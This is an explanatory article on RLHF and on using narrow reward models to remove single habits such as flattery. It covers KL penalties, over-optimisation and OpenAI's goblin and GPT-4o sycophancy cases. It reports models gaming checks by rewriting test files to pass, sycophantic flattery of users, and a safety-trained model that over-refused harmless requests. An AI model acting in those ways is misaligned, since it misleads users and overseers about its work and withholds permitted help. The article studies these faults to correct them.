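# Narrow reward models for correcting one unwanted behaviour in a language model

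## How training rewards shape a language model's habits

A narrow reward model is a model, usually a small one, that scores a response only on whether it shows one named behaviour. Suppose a large language model has a single bad habit, such as flattering users, repeating a verbal tic or calling software tools that do not exist. Its developer could train a narrow reward model to penalise only that habit, use it to train a specialist copy of a model, and then transfer the specialist's change to the general model that people use. Whether such an indirect fix for a small fault is worth the trouble depends largely on how the model acquired the fault, and so on how developers train language models.

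### From next tokens to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

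Here x is the prompt, y is the response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and π is the model, usually called the "policy". Any habit a model has is a pattern in the probabilities it assigns to tokens. A model that flatters assigns too high a probability to the tokens of "What a great question" after an ordinary question. Correcting the habit means moving probability away from some continuations and, ideally, leaving all the others unchanged.

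Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's weights (its internal parameters) to make the text in a very large collection, mostly from the web, more probable. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may go on to ask for the capital of Germany (an example from Lambert's 2025 textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to answer, using example conversations. It uses the same loss as pretraining, the negative log-probability of the next token, but applies it only to the tokens of the answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template for the field, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

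This kind of fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples. Each example shows the model one thing to write, but not what to avoid or which of two acceptable answers is better. To teach the model those things, developers need a way to grade what it writes itself.

### Reinforcement learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The prompts usually come from a fixed dataset, and each entire response counts as one action, with one score given at the end. This set-up is simpler than in robotics or games, where an agent takes many steps through a changing environment and may collect a reward at every step.

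For each token in a response, the update has this form:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | text before it)

The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more probable. The advantage, A, measures how much better the response did than an average one. The token becomes more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

A common way to calculate a response's advantage, A, is to subtract the average score of the other responses to the same prompt from its own score. Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem, two right (score 1) and two wrong (score 0). For each right answer, the other three average 1/3, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For each wrong answer, the other three average 2/3, so its advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The algorithm then applies each response's advantage to every token in that response.

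Developers train reward models to score tact, clarity and most of the other qualities people want from a chatbot, because a program can't check these the way it can check the answer to a maths problem.

### Reward models and preference pairs

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that has already been through fine-tuning and add a small output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. The training data consists of pairs. A human rater, or another AI system, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

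P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first response is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Only differences matter. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing taken alone.

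A preference pair records which answer a rater chose, but not why. If the better-argued answer is also longer or compliments the user, the reward model still gets only one bit of information covering all these differences.

Developers rarely rely on a single reward model. Lambert and Timbers (2026) point out in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, already had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Later recipes mix reward models with automatic checks of maths and code. The main reward signal is the combined score from all these reward models, graders and rules, and training raises this total.

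### The price of moving away from the starting point

Reward models make mistakes, and a strong optimiser will find them. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave those tokens high scores. The general name for the problem is over-optimisation: raising a reward model's score past the point where the quality it stands for improves. The standard guard against it is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. Developers train it to maximise

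E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward over responses the model itself generates. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from just before reinforcement learning, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. The larger β is, the more reward is needed to offset a given departure from the reference.

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

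KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

with the sum running over all possible outcomes t. Take a model whose replies can begin with only two tokens, "Great" and "The". The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which with natural logarithms comes to 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. Had training changed nothing, it would be zero.

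KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. With the reference first, the same numbers give 0.51. With the trained model first, as in the objective above, each token is weighted by how often the model now uses it, and the penalty is largest for tokens that the reference hardly ever used. If the reference had given "Great" a probability of 0.01 and "The" 0.99, the same move to 0.9 and 0.1 would give a divergence of 3.82, about ten times as much. In a real run, the training code takes text the model has just written, computes its log-probability under both models, and averages the difference, rather than summing over all possible responses.

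The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy, π_opt, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the total of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities again sum to one. The proof divides the objective by −β, which turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. For each prompt, that average equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, the minimum is where π equals π_opt.

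Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, and except for rewards of a very special form it is too hard to compute, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes. Developers therefore cannot just write the solution down and use it; reinforcement learning moves towards it step by step. But Z(x) cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, and then the formula becomes quite informative:

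odds after training = odds before × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a model has two possible replies, identical except that one opens with a compliment. The reference model produces the one with the compliment 10% of the time, and its reward is 0.1 higher. The solution includes the compliment in 12% of replies when β is 0.5, 45% when β is 0.05, and 94% when β is 0.02. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

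One can also run the formula backwards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on preference pairs without a separate reward model, rearranges it to read

r(x, y) = β × log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The reward can be recovered from the policy shift, which is the change in the model's token probabilities between a checkpoint before training and one after it. The recovered reward differs from the original only by a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt, so anyone with both checkpoints can in effect reconstruct what the training rewarded.

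All this describes an ideal end point that real training runs don't reach. According to Lambert, many recipes for training models to reason step by step have also dropped the KL penalty. With β at zero, the ideal solution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The training process, rather than the objective, keeps such a model near its starting point.

### Why a total score teaches habits nobody asked for

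If both right answers among the four to the maths problem happen to open with "Great question!" and neither wrong one does, the tokens of that greeting get an advantage of 2/3, the same as the tokens of the algebra, even though the grader checked only the final number. This happens because each response gets a single score, and the algorithm has no way to divide it among the tokens. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and more computationally demanding algorithm, trains an additional network to estimate, at each token, how well the response will score, and uses those estimates to give each token its own advantage. These advantages are still based on a score for the whole response.

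One batch doesn't show whether training will make the greeting more common. If the greeting is unrelated to the score, it will also appear on wrong answers in the next batch, and over thousands of prompts the updates for and against it will roughly cancel. They won't cancel if the greeting tends to occur with higher scores. Raters may slightly prefer answers that compliment the user, in which case the reward model will have learned that preference. Even if raters have no such preference, the model may greet the user more often when it writes in a careful, worked-out style that gets more problems right. Training then reinforces the style, and the greeting becomes more common along with it.

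Even a weak association with reward can produce a conspicuous habit if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is low enough. In the example above, a reward difference of 0.1 raised the share of replies containing the compliment from 10% to 45% at the middle setting of β. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference corresponds to raters choosing the flattering reply 52.5% of the time, a preference so slight that no rater would notice having it.

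Familiar chatbot habits fit this account. Lambert lists stock openings such as "Certainly!", hedging, excessive apology and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. He attributes the length of chatbot answers partly to raters, who on average prefer longer ones. He considers it an open question which training errors produce which faults, so the account does not establish the cause in any particular case. Developers do sometimes find the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's frequent goblin metaphors to a reward meant for a playful personality.

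By the same arithmetic, a penalty of size d on an unwanted behaviour multiplies its odds by exp(−d/β), which can make the behaviour very rare but never eliminates it. A penalty applied to whole responses also makes whatever tends to accompany the behaviour less common, such as ordinary warmth in a model that flatters.

### Three remedies

Two of the possible remedies use distillation, which trains one model, the student, to match the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from text it did not write, usually the teacher's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's token probabilities for that text.

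On-policy distillation has recently become a common last step in building large models. Lambert and Timbers describe how several laboratories have replaced the single pipeline of 2022, which consisted of fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Developers there now train a number of specialist models in fields such as maths and coding, then distil them all into one student. Using a specialist to remove a habit, rather than to add a skill, is a less familiar idea, and there are two alternatives to it.

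The most direct way to correct an unwanted habit is to change the main reward signal so that the total reward no longer favours it, then train the general model on the corrected signal. Alternatively, the developer can leave that signal alone, train a specialist by reinforcement learning against a narrow reward model, and distil the specialist's change into the general model. The third option needs no reward model. The developer adds a corrective instruction to the general model's context to create a hint-conditioned teacher, then distils from this teacher until the model behaves the same way without the instruction.

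## Building a reward model that scores a single behaviour

Researchers built separate models to score particular kinds of misbehaviour before anyone proposed training a specialist with such models. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, 23 written rules and a "rule model" that estimated the probability that a conversation had broken a given rule. In 2023, Llama 2 used a separate reward model for safety, and the training method Safe RLHF paired a "cost model" for harm with a reward model for helpfulness. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced much of the human labelling with a language model that answered yes-or-no questions about each response.

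Unlike a narrow reward model, all four cover many behaviours at once, and their developers used the scores to train the main model. But the Sparrow and OpenAI papers describe in some detail what is needed to score one named behaviour reliably.

### Writing the definition

Two people labelling responses as flattery will disagree, so the developer needs to define it. A usable definition might be that the response praises the user, or the user's question or work, although the user did not ask for an assessment or the work does not merit the praise. This leaves borderline cases, such as praising a good essay when the user asked whether it was good, congratulating a beginner whose first program runs, or writing a requested story in which one character flatters another. The developer has to decide each case in writing, because labellers will otherwise follow their own taste. Mu and colleagues saw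 this happen when annotators ranked replies to messages about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries.

The Sparrow team kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand without other context, and wrote exceptions into the rule. The ban on financial advice, for instance, exempts general questions about investment. Mu and colleagues went further and broke their policy into "propositions", such as whether a response contains a short apology or criticises the user's values. They observed that language models answer such specific questions more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. This is probably the best reason to expect a narrow reward model to work.

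### Collecting pairs that differ in one respect

An ordinary preference pair does not show why the rater preferred one response. A narrow dataset can remove this ambiguity by pairing responses that differ only in the target behaviour. For flattery, such a pair can be made by deleting the compliment from a flattering response. If every pair is made this way, the edited version is always shorter, and a reward model could sort every pair correctly by length alone. Some edited versions should therefore replace the compliment with a neutral sentence, and some should be longer than the originals.

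Small models may be especially prone to such shortcuts. Among models trained with Direct Preference Optimization and related methods, smaller ones relied more on simple features such as length, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

Mu and colleagues generated their comparison data by having a language model write four responses with specified traits to each of about 6,700 prompts. If the right answer was a refusal, the four were a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults (such as a judgmental tone or an abrupt change of subject), and one response that complied. The program automatically checked each response for the intended traits and generated a new one if it failed. Since the final scorer was just a weighted sum of about twenty features, roughly 300 prompts per category were enough to fit it.

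Gaps in the data can matter more than its size. The same team trained a comparison model on human-labelled safety data, and the first version scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The data had too few examples of refusals ranked low because the request was harmless. Similarly, a reward model trained on flattery data without examples of well-earned praise could learn to penalise all praise.

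Sparrow's data came from raters who were each shown one rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. This method yields text the model actually writes, which synthetic pairs may not resemble. To protect the raters, the team collected less data on sensitive rules, and training failed to reduce violations of five of these, which covered stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suspect that the lack of data contributed, along with other causes such as web pages that supported the bad answers.

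### Choosing the form

Some behaviours can be scored without a reward model. A program can catch a call to a nonexistent tool by comparing the tool's name with the list of real ones. A word list works nearly as well for a verbal tic, but it can also flag legitimate uses of a word, as OpenAI's search for creature words did with "frog". Flattery can take almost any wording, so a scorer has to process the whole response.

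A classifier gives the probability that a response shows the behaviour. Sparrow's rule model was a classifier made by fine-tuning the upper layers of a 70-billion-parameter language model to answer "Yes" or "No". It took both a conversation and the text of a rule as input, so one model could handle all the rules.

A pairwise model, trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, suits behaviours that come in degrees, because a rater can often say which of two replies is more flattering without being able to put a number on either. But training fits only the differences between scores, so no particular score means that a reply is free of flattery. The model will still score one of two replies without flattery slightly higher, and reinforcement learning will optimise for that difference, whereas a good classifier scores both near zero.

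The last option is a prompted judge, a general language model that receives the definition and the response and answers yes or no. The developer reads the score off the probabilities of those two words. Mu and colleagues used such a judge and tuned its prompts by hand against 518 responses that they had labelled themselves. Accuracy on these responses depended steeply on the judge's size:

| Judge | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy |
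|---|---|---|
| Large (about the size of GPT-4) | 100% | 93.6% |
| Medium | about 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Small | about 0.1% | 68.0% |
| Extra small | about 0.001% | 43.8% |

The smallest judge did worse than guessing. Chatbots trained with smaller judges also refused more harmless requests than those trained with larger ones. A developer who wants a small scorer will therefore probably have to fine-tune it, perhaps on labels from a large judge, rather than just prompt it.

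### Calibrating and testing the score

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the behaviour occurs, so that about 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 show the behaviour. Training on matched pairs makes the scores too high in use, because half of the training responses show the behaviour but perhaps only 2% of responses in use do. To correct for this, the developer multiplies the predicted odds by the odds of the behaviour in use divided by its odds in training, which is (0.02/0.98) / (0.5/0.5), or about 0.02. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of about 0.18 to 1, a probability of 16%. The developer can then rescale the raw scores to fit a set of held-out labels, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

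A random sample of the data makes a weak test set because it closely resembles the training set. A better test set consists of whole contexts held out from training, such as a language, a subject or long conversations, plus prompts likely to cause false positives. One public set of such prompts, XSTest, includes the question "How can I kill a Python process?" Before reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues also counted how often their combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one on held-out prompts.

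A developer needs a large test set to measure a low false alarm rate. If the reward model raises 30 false alarms on 1,000 clean responses, the rate is 3%, give or take one point. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, the developer needs about 1,500 clean responses with no false alarms.

### What a perfect scorer would do

Suppose the scorer makes no mistakes. Let b(x, y) be 1 if response y to prompt x shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let the reward be −λ × b(x, y), where λ is the size of the penalty. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

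π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(−λ × b(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

There are only two cases. A response without the behaviour has its probability divided by Z(x). A response with it has its probability multiplied by exp(−λ/β) and then divided by Z(x). If p is the total probability that the reference model gives to responses with the behaviour, then Z(x) = (1 − p) + p × exp(−λ/β), which is easy to compute, unlike the general sum over all responses. Dividing the new total for responses with the behaviour by the new total for the rest removes Z(x):

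odds after training = odds before × exp(−λ/β)

If a model replies to a prompt with flattery 20% of the time and λ/β is 3, the odds of flattery fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.0498 = 0.0124, and the share of flattering replies falls to about 1.2%. Every clean reply becomes 1.23 times as probable as before, so one that was three times as probable as another still is. In this ideal case, the penalty moves probability from the flattering replies to all the others in proportion, as a narrow correction should.

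The change is also small in KL divergence, at 0.17. Removing the behaviour entirely would require a divergence of −log(1 − p), or 0.22.

Two qualifications apply even with a perfect scorer. First, the formula holds for each prompt separately. If the 20% is an average over some prompts that nearly always draw flattery and many that never do, the penalty achieves less, because a rate of 90% on one prompt falls only to 31%. Second, the penalty leaves the clean replies unchanged relative to each other, but it can still change how common other traits are if clean replies differ as a group from flattering ones. If 90% of flattering replies and 40% of clean ones are warm in tone, the overall share of warm replies drops from 50% to 41%, although the scorer never penalised warmth.

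A developer can preview the penalty's effects without training the language model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from a reference model and reweighted each by the exponential of its reward. Doing the same with a narrow reward model would show which responses the penalty suppresses.

### What errors do

A scorer's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a habit appears in 2% of 1,000 responses, and the scorer detects 95% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The scorer flags 19 of the 20 responses that show the habit, along with about 29 of the 980 clean ones. Only about 39% of the flagged responses show the habit, and the other 61% are clean but receive the same penalty.

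The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2% for nine in ten flags to be correct. The problem also gets worse as the correction succeeds. Once the habit appears in only 0.2% of responses, about 6% of the same scorer's flags are correct, so nearly all the responses it penalises are harmless.

False alarms are seldom random. A flattery scorer will tend to flag thanks, encouragement and deserved praise, and training will remove some of these. Missed cases also follow a pattern. If the scorer misses 5% of flattering replies because they flatter in an unusual way, the penalty doesn't apply to them. With this scorer, the flattery rate in the earlier example falls from 20% to 2.4% instead of 1.2%, and even an enormous penalty could not push it below about 1.3%. About half of the flattery left at 2.4% is the kind the scorer misses. This is a mild, static form of the problem that arises when a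 model is trained against a detector until it fools it.

### Over-optimisation

That arithmetic assumes fixed error rates, but they change because the specialist's text changes during training and the scorer has to judge responses unlike those it learned from. This is how over-optimisation arises, and the standard demonstration is still an experiment by Gao and colleagues. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these pairs, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score throughout.

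The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

where a describes the early gain and b the later damage. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a modest change in b moves it a long way. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.33 moves the peak from a divergence of about 20 to about 58. In the experiments, a hardly depended on the size of the proxy and b fell steadily as the proxy grew. Small reward models therefore gave out sooner. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters barely beat chance, and the authors left them out.

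Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to text outside the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may well be better among ordinary answers, so the proxy learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. A small scorer is more exposed to this problem because it is more likely to have learned such a rule in place of the behaviour itself. Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because if the proxy were the true quality plus random error, some of the optimisation would be wasted on the error but quality would, on standard assumptions, keep rising.

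The amount of data also matters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were close to chance, and going over the same data four times did not help. Aouad and colleagues have since repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a term that rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost equally well, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows the square root. Their theory implies that the divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

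Both experiments concern overall quality, which can always improve further, whereas correcting a single habit is complete once the habit disappears. If a fraction p of responses to a prompt show the habit, removing it takes a divergence of −log(1 − p), which is 0.22 for a prompt with 20% flattery. Picking the best of 1,000 responses, which is around where reward models begin to become less reliable, corresponds to a divergence of about 6. A narrow correction can therefore in principle stop long before the reward model becomes unreliable. A divergence far above −log(1 − p) suggests that training is changing something other than the habit.

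The figure is only a guide. Reinforcement learning requires much more divergence than selection for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. A KL penalty helped little in their runs, where it acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Refreshing the scorer

If the scorer fails because the text has changed, the natural fix is to label some of the new text and retrain the scorer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how well this works in two settings. In the first, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments. In both, the "expert" was a stronger Claude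 model that wrote a critique and a score out of 100, and the proxy reward model was built on the model being trained.

To set an upper limit, they trained directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the expert's average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured what share of this gain they could recover with fewer expert judgements. Training against a proxy that was guided only by a prompt and never updated recovered 8% for the stories and 39% for the plans before the expert's score began to fall.

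Updating the proxy's prompt helped only with the stories. After each round of training, the expert graded new samples, and a strong model used the expert's critiques to write a better grading guide. For the stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert judgements. For the plans, it also recovered about 35%, which was no better than leaving the prompt unchanged.

Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's full critiques worked much better. For the stories, it recovered the whole gain with 20,000 initial judgements and 10,000 more per round, and about 80% of the gain with 3,000 initially and 1,500 per round. For the plans, it recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the expert judgements.

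Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, without the critiques, using as much data as their largest story run. It was over-optimised within 200 steps after every refresh. This result bears most directly on narrow reward models, which usually learn from bare labels of this kind. A narrow reward model's task is far simpler than judging a story, so it may take longer to be over-optimised, but recording why a labeller marked a response as flattering seems like an easy precaution.

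They found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had set in, so in the prompt experiments they checked about 100 samples with the expert every 50 steps. They also compared proxies before training by correlating each proxy's advantages with the expert's within each prompt, which takes roughly 1,000 expert judgements. A higher correlation usually meant a better run, but in some later rounds the expert's score fell while the correlation was still positive. Each method had only one or two runs and the expert was a language model, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the ranking of the methods.

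### When narrow scorers pile up

A developer who corrects one habit this way will soon have others to correct. If each scorer has a 3% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, ten scorers will wrongly flag 26% of clean responses at least once. With 23 scorers, as many as Sparrow had rules, that rises to about half. Glaese and colleagues averaged the rule scores instead of adding them up, then put the average and the preference score on a common scale and added the two. Averaging limits the effect of false alarms, but breaking one of the 23 rules also moves the average by only 1/23. Computation was less of a problem, because one model scored all the rules and could reuse most of its work on a conversation.

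Training one reward model on several kinds of judgement can make it less accurate on some of them. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a seesaw effect and measured it in judges that write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning on maths comparisons reached 96.4% accuracy on the maths part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Adding code comparisons to the training data lowered this to 94.0%, and adding safety comparisons lowered it to 92.6%, while accuracy on safety rose by 14 points.

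Their remedy is to train three separate judges, for maths, code and safety, and then merge them into one student model by on-policy distillation. Training raises the probability of a token in the student's critique if the judge for that subject gave it a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it if the judge gave it a lower one. Maths critiques are long and made up 63% of all tokens, so the method reweights the subjects to stop maths from dominating. Without the reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety.

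Across eight benchmarks and two base models, the merged judge's average accuracy was about 5% higher, in relative terms, than the average for a judge trained on the mixed data. With one of the base models, it roughly matched the three specialists. However, it scored lower than the mixed-data judge on one creative writing test, with 65.0% against 67.7%.

Each of these judges covers a whole subject. Merging twenty detectors for single habits may be easier, because each has less to learn, or harder, because their definitions can conflict. For example, a scorer that penalises flattery and one that penalises coldness will score many of the same sentences differently. The benchmarks also measure only how often a judge picks the better of two responses, not how long the merged judge would remain reliable while a model is trained to raise its score.

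## The case for changing the main reward signal

Correcting a model with a narrow reward model does not change the main reward signal. If that signal still scores flattering replies slightly higher, further training on it will bring the flattery back. With the reward difference of 0.1 and the β of 0.05 from the earlier example, ideal training multiplies the odds of flattery by 7.4. If a specialist has brought the rate down to 1%, one more round of training on the old signal raises it to 7%. A second round, with the model from the first as its reference, raises it to 36%, and a third to 80%. Real runs stop short of these rates, but they move in the same direction.

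Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. For a given prompt,

new rate − old rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the old rate of the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's responses that show it, and m₀ is the same average over the responses that don't. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If training is gentle, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. Training can amplify a bias in the reward but can't create one, they argue, so the cause must lie in the reward itself.

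Reinforcement learning can make a very rare habit common. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave small open models arithmetic puzzles in one file and the test that checked the answer in another. A model could cheat by rewriting either file so that the test passed. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning on passing the test, only two learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. These models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but two of them reached rates of 80–90% during it. One model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, never learned to cheat. Cheating also earned the full reward, a far stronger incentive than a slight preference for compliments, so a stylistic habit would probably return more slowly.

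A developer can fix the main reward signal by removing the term that favours the unwanted behaviour, retraining the general reward model, or adding a penalty to the total reward.

### Removing the faulty term

OpenAI's work on ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" is the best-documented case of the first repair. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. This did not seem alarming at the time, but OpenAI looked again after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

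This time the company found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Some of this was predictable, because the personality's system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) included a request for playful language.

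To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, though OpenAI does not report how much higher. The method essentially measures the reward gap in Shapira and colleagues' formula, and it requires only saved outputs and their scores, with no new training.

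The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. It also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

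Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small models to show one of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Models trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under most other prompts. With some other training prompts, the models mentioned goblins mostly under the prompt used in training. Behaviours spread further when the training prompt's effect on the model's internal activations was closer to that of the default prompt, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward given in one mode will affect only that mode. These models learned from examples rather than rewards, so the results support OpenAI's explanation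 only indirectly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing it in Codex. After the release, one user reported that it could not stop calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*.

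As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that Codex sends to the model. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, was never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are unambiguously relevant.

Removing a faulty reward stops a habit from growing but doesn't reverse it. Once the reward difference is zero, the formula multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(0) = 1, so further training leaves its rate unchanged. To remove the habit, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before it appeared or counteract it in some other way.

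The training data may also matter as much as the reward. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning one of their most susceptible models, then ran the same reinforcement learning with the same exploitable test. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, even though the reward still favoured it, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. This qualifies the case for changing the main reward. However, the model trained on the unfiltered examples also started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero, so a developer can't tell from a low initial rate whether cheating will stay rare or increase.

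### When a new term upsets the balance

The goblin reward favoured the habit directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a subtler problem from a year earlier. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

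The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It also believes that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and does not report an experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

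Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores flattering replies 0.2 lower than otherwise identical ones, and user ratings score them 0.3 higher. The model flatters 10% of the time before training, and β is 0.05.

| Weight on user ratings | Total difference for flattering replies | Flattery after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 4% |
| 1 | +0.1 | 45% |

The primary signal is the same in all three rows, so a composite reward can start to favour a habit even though nobody has changed the term that used to suppress it. Testing the primary signal alone would not reveal the problem.

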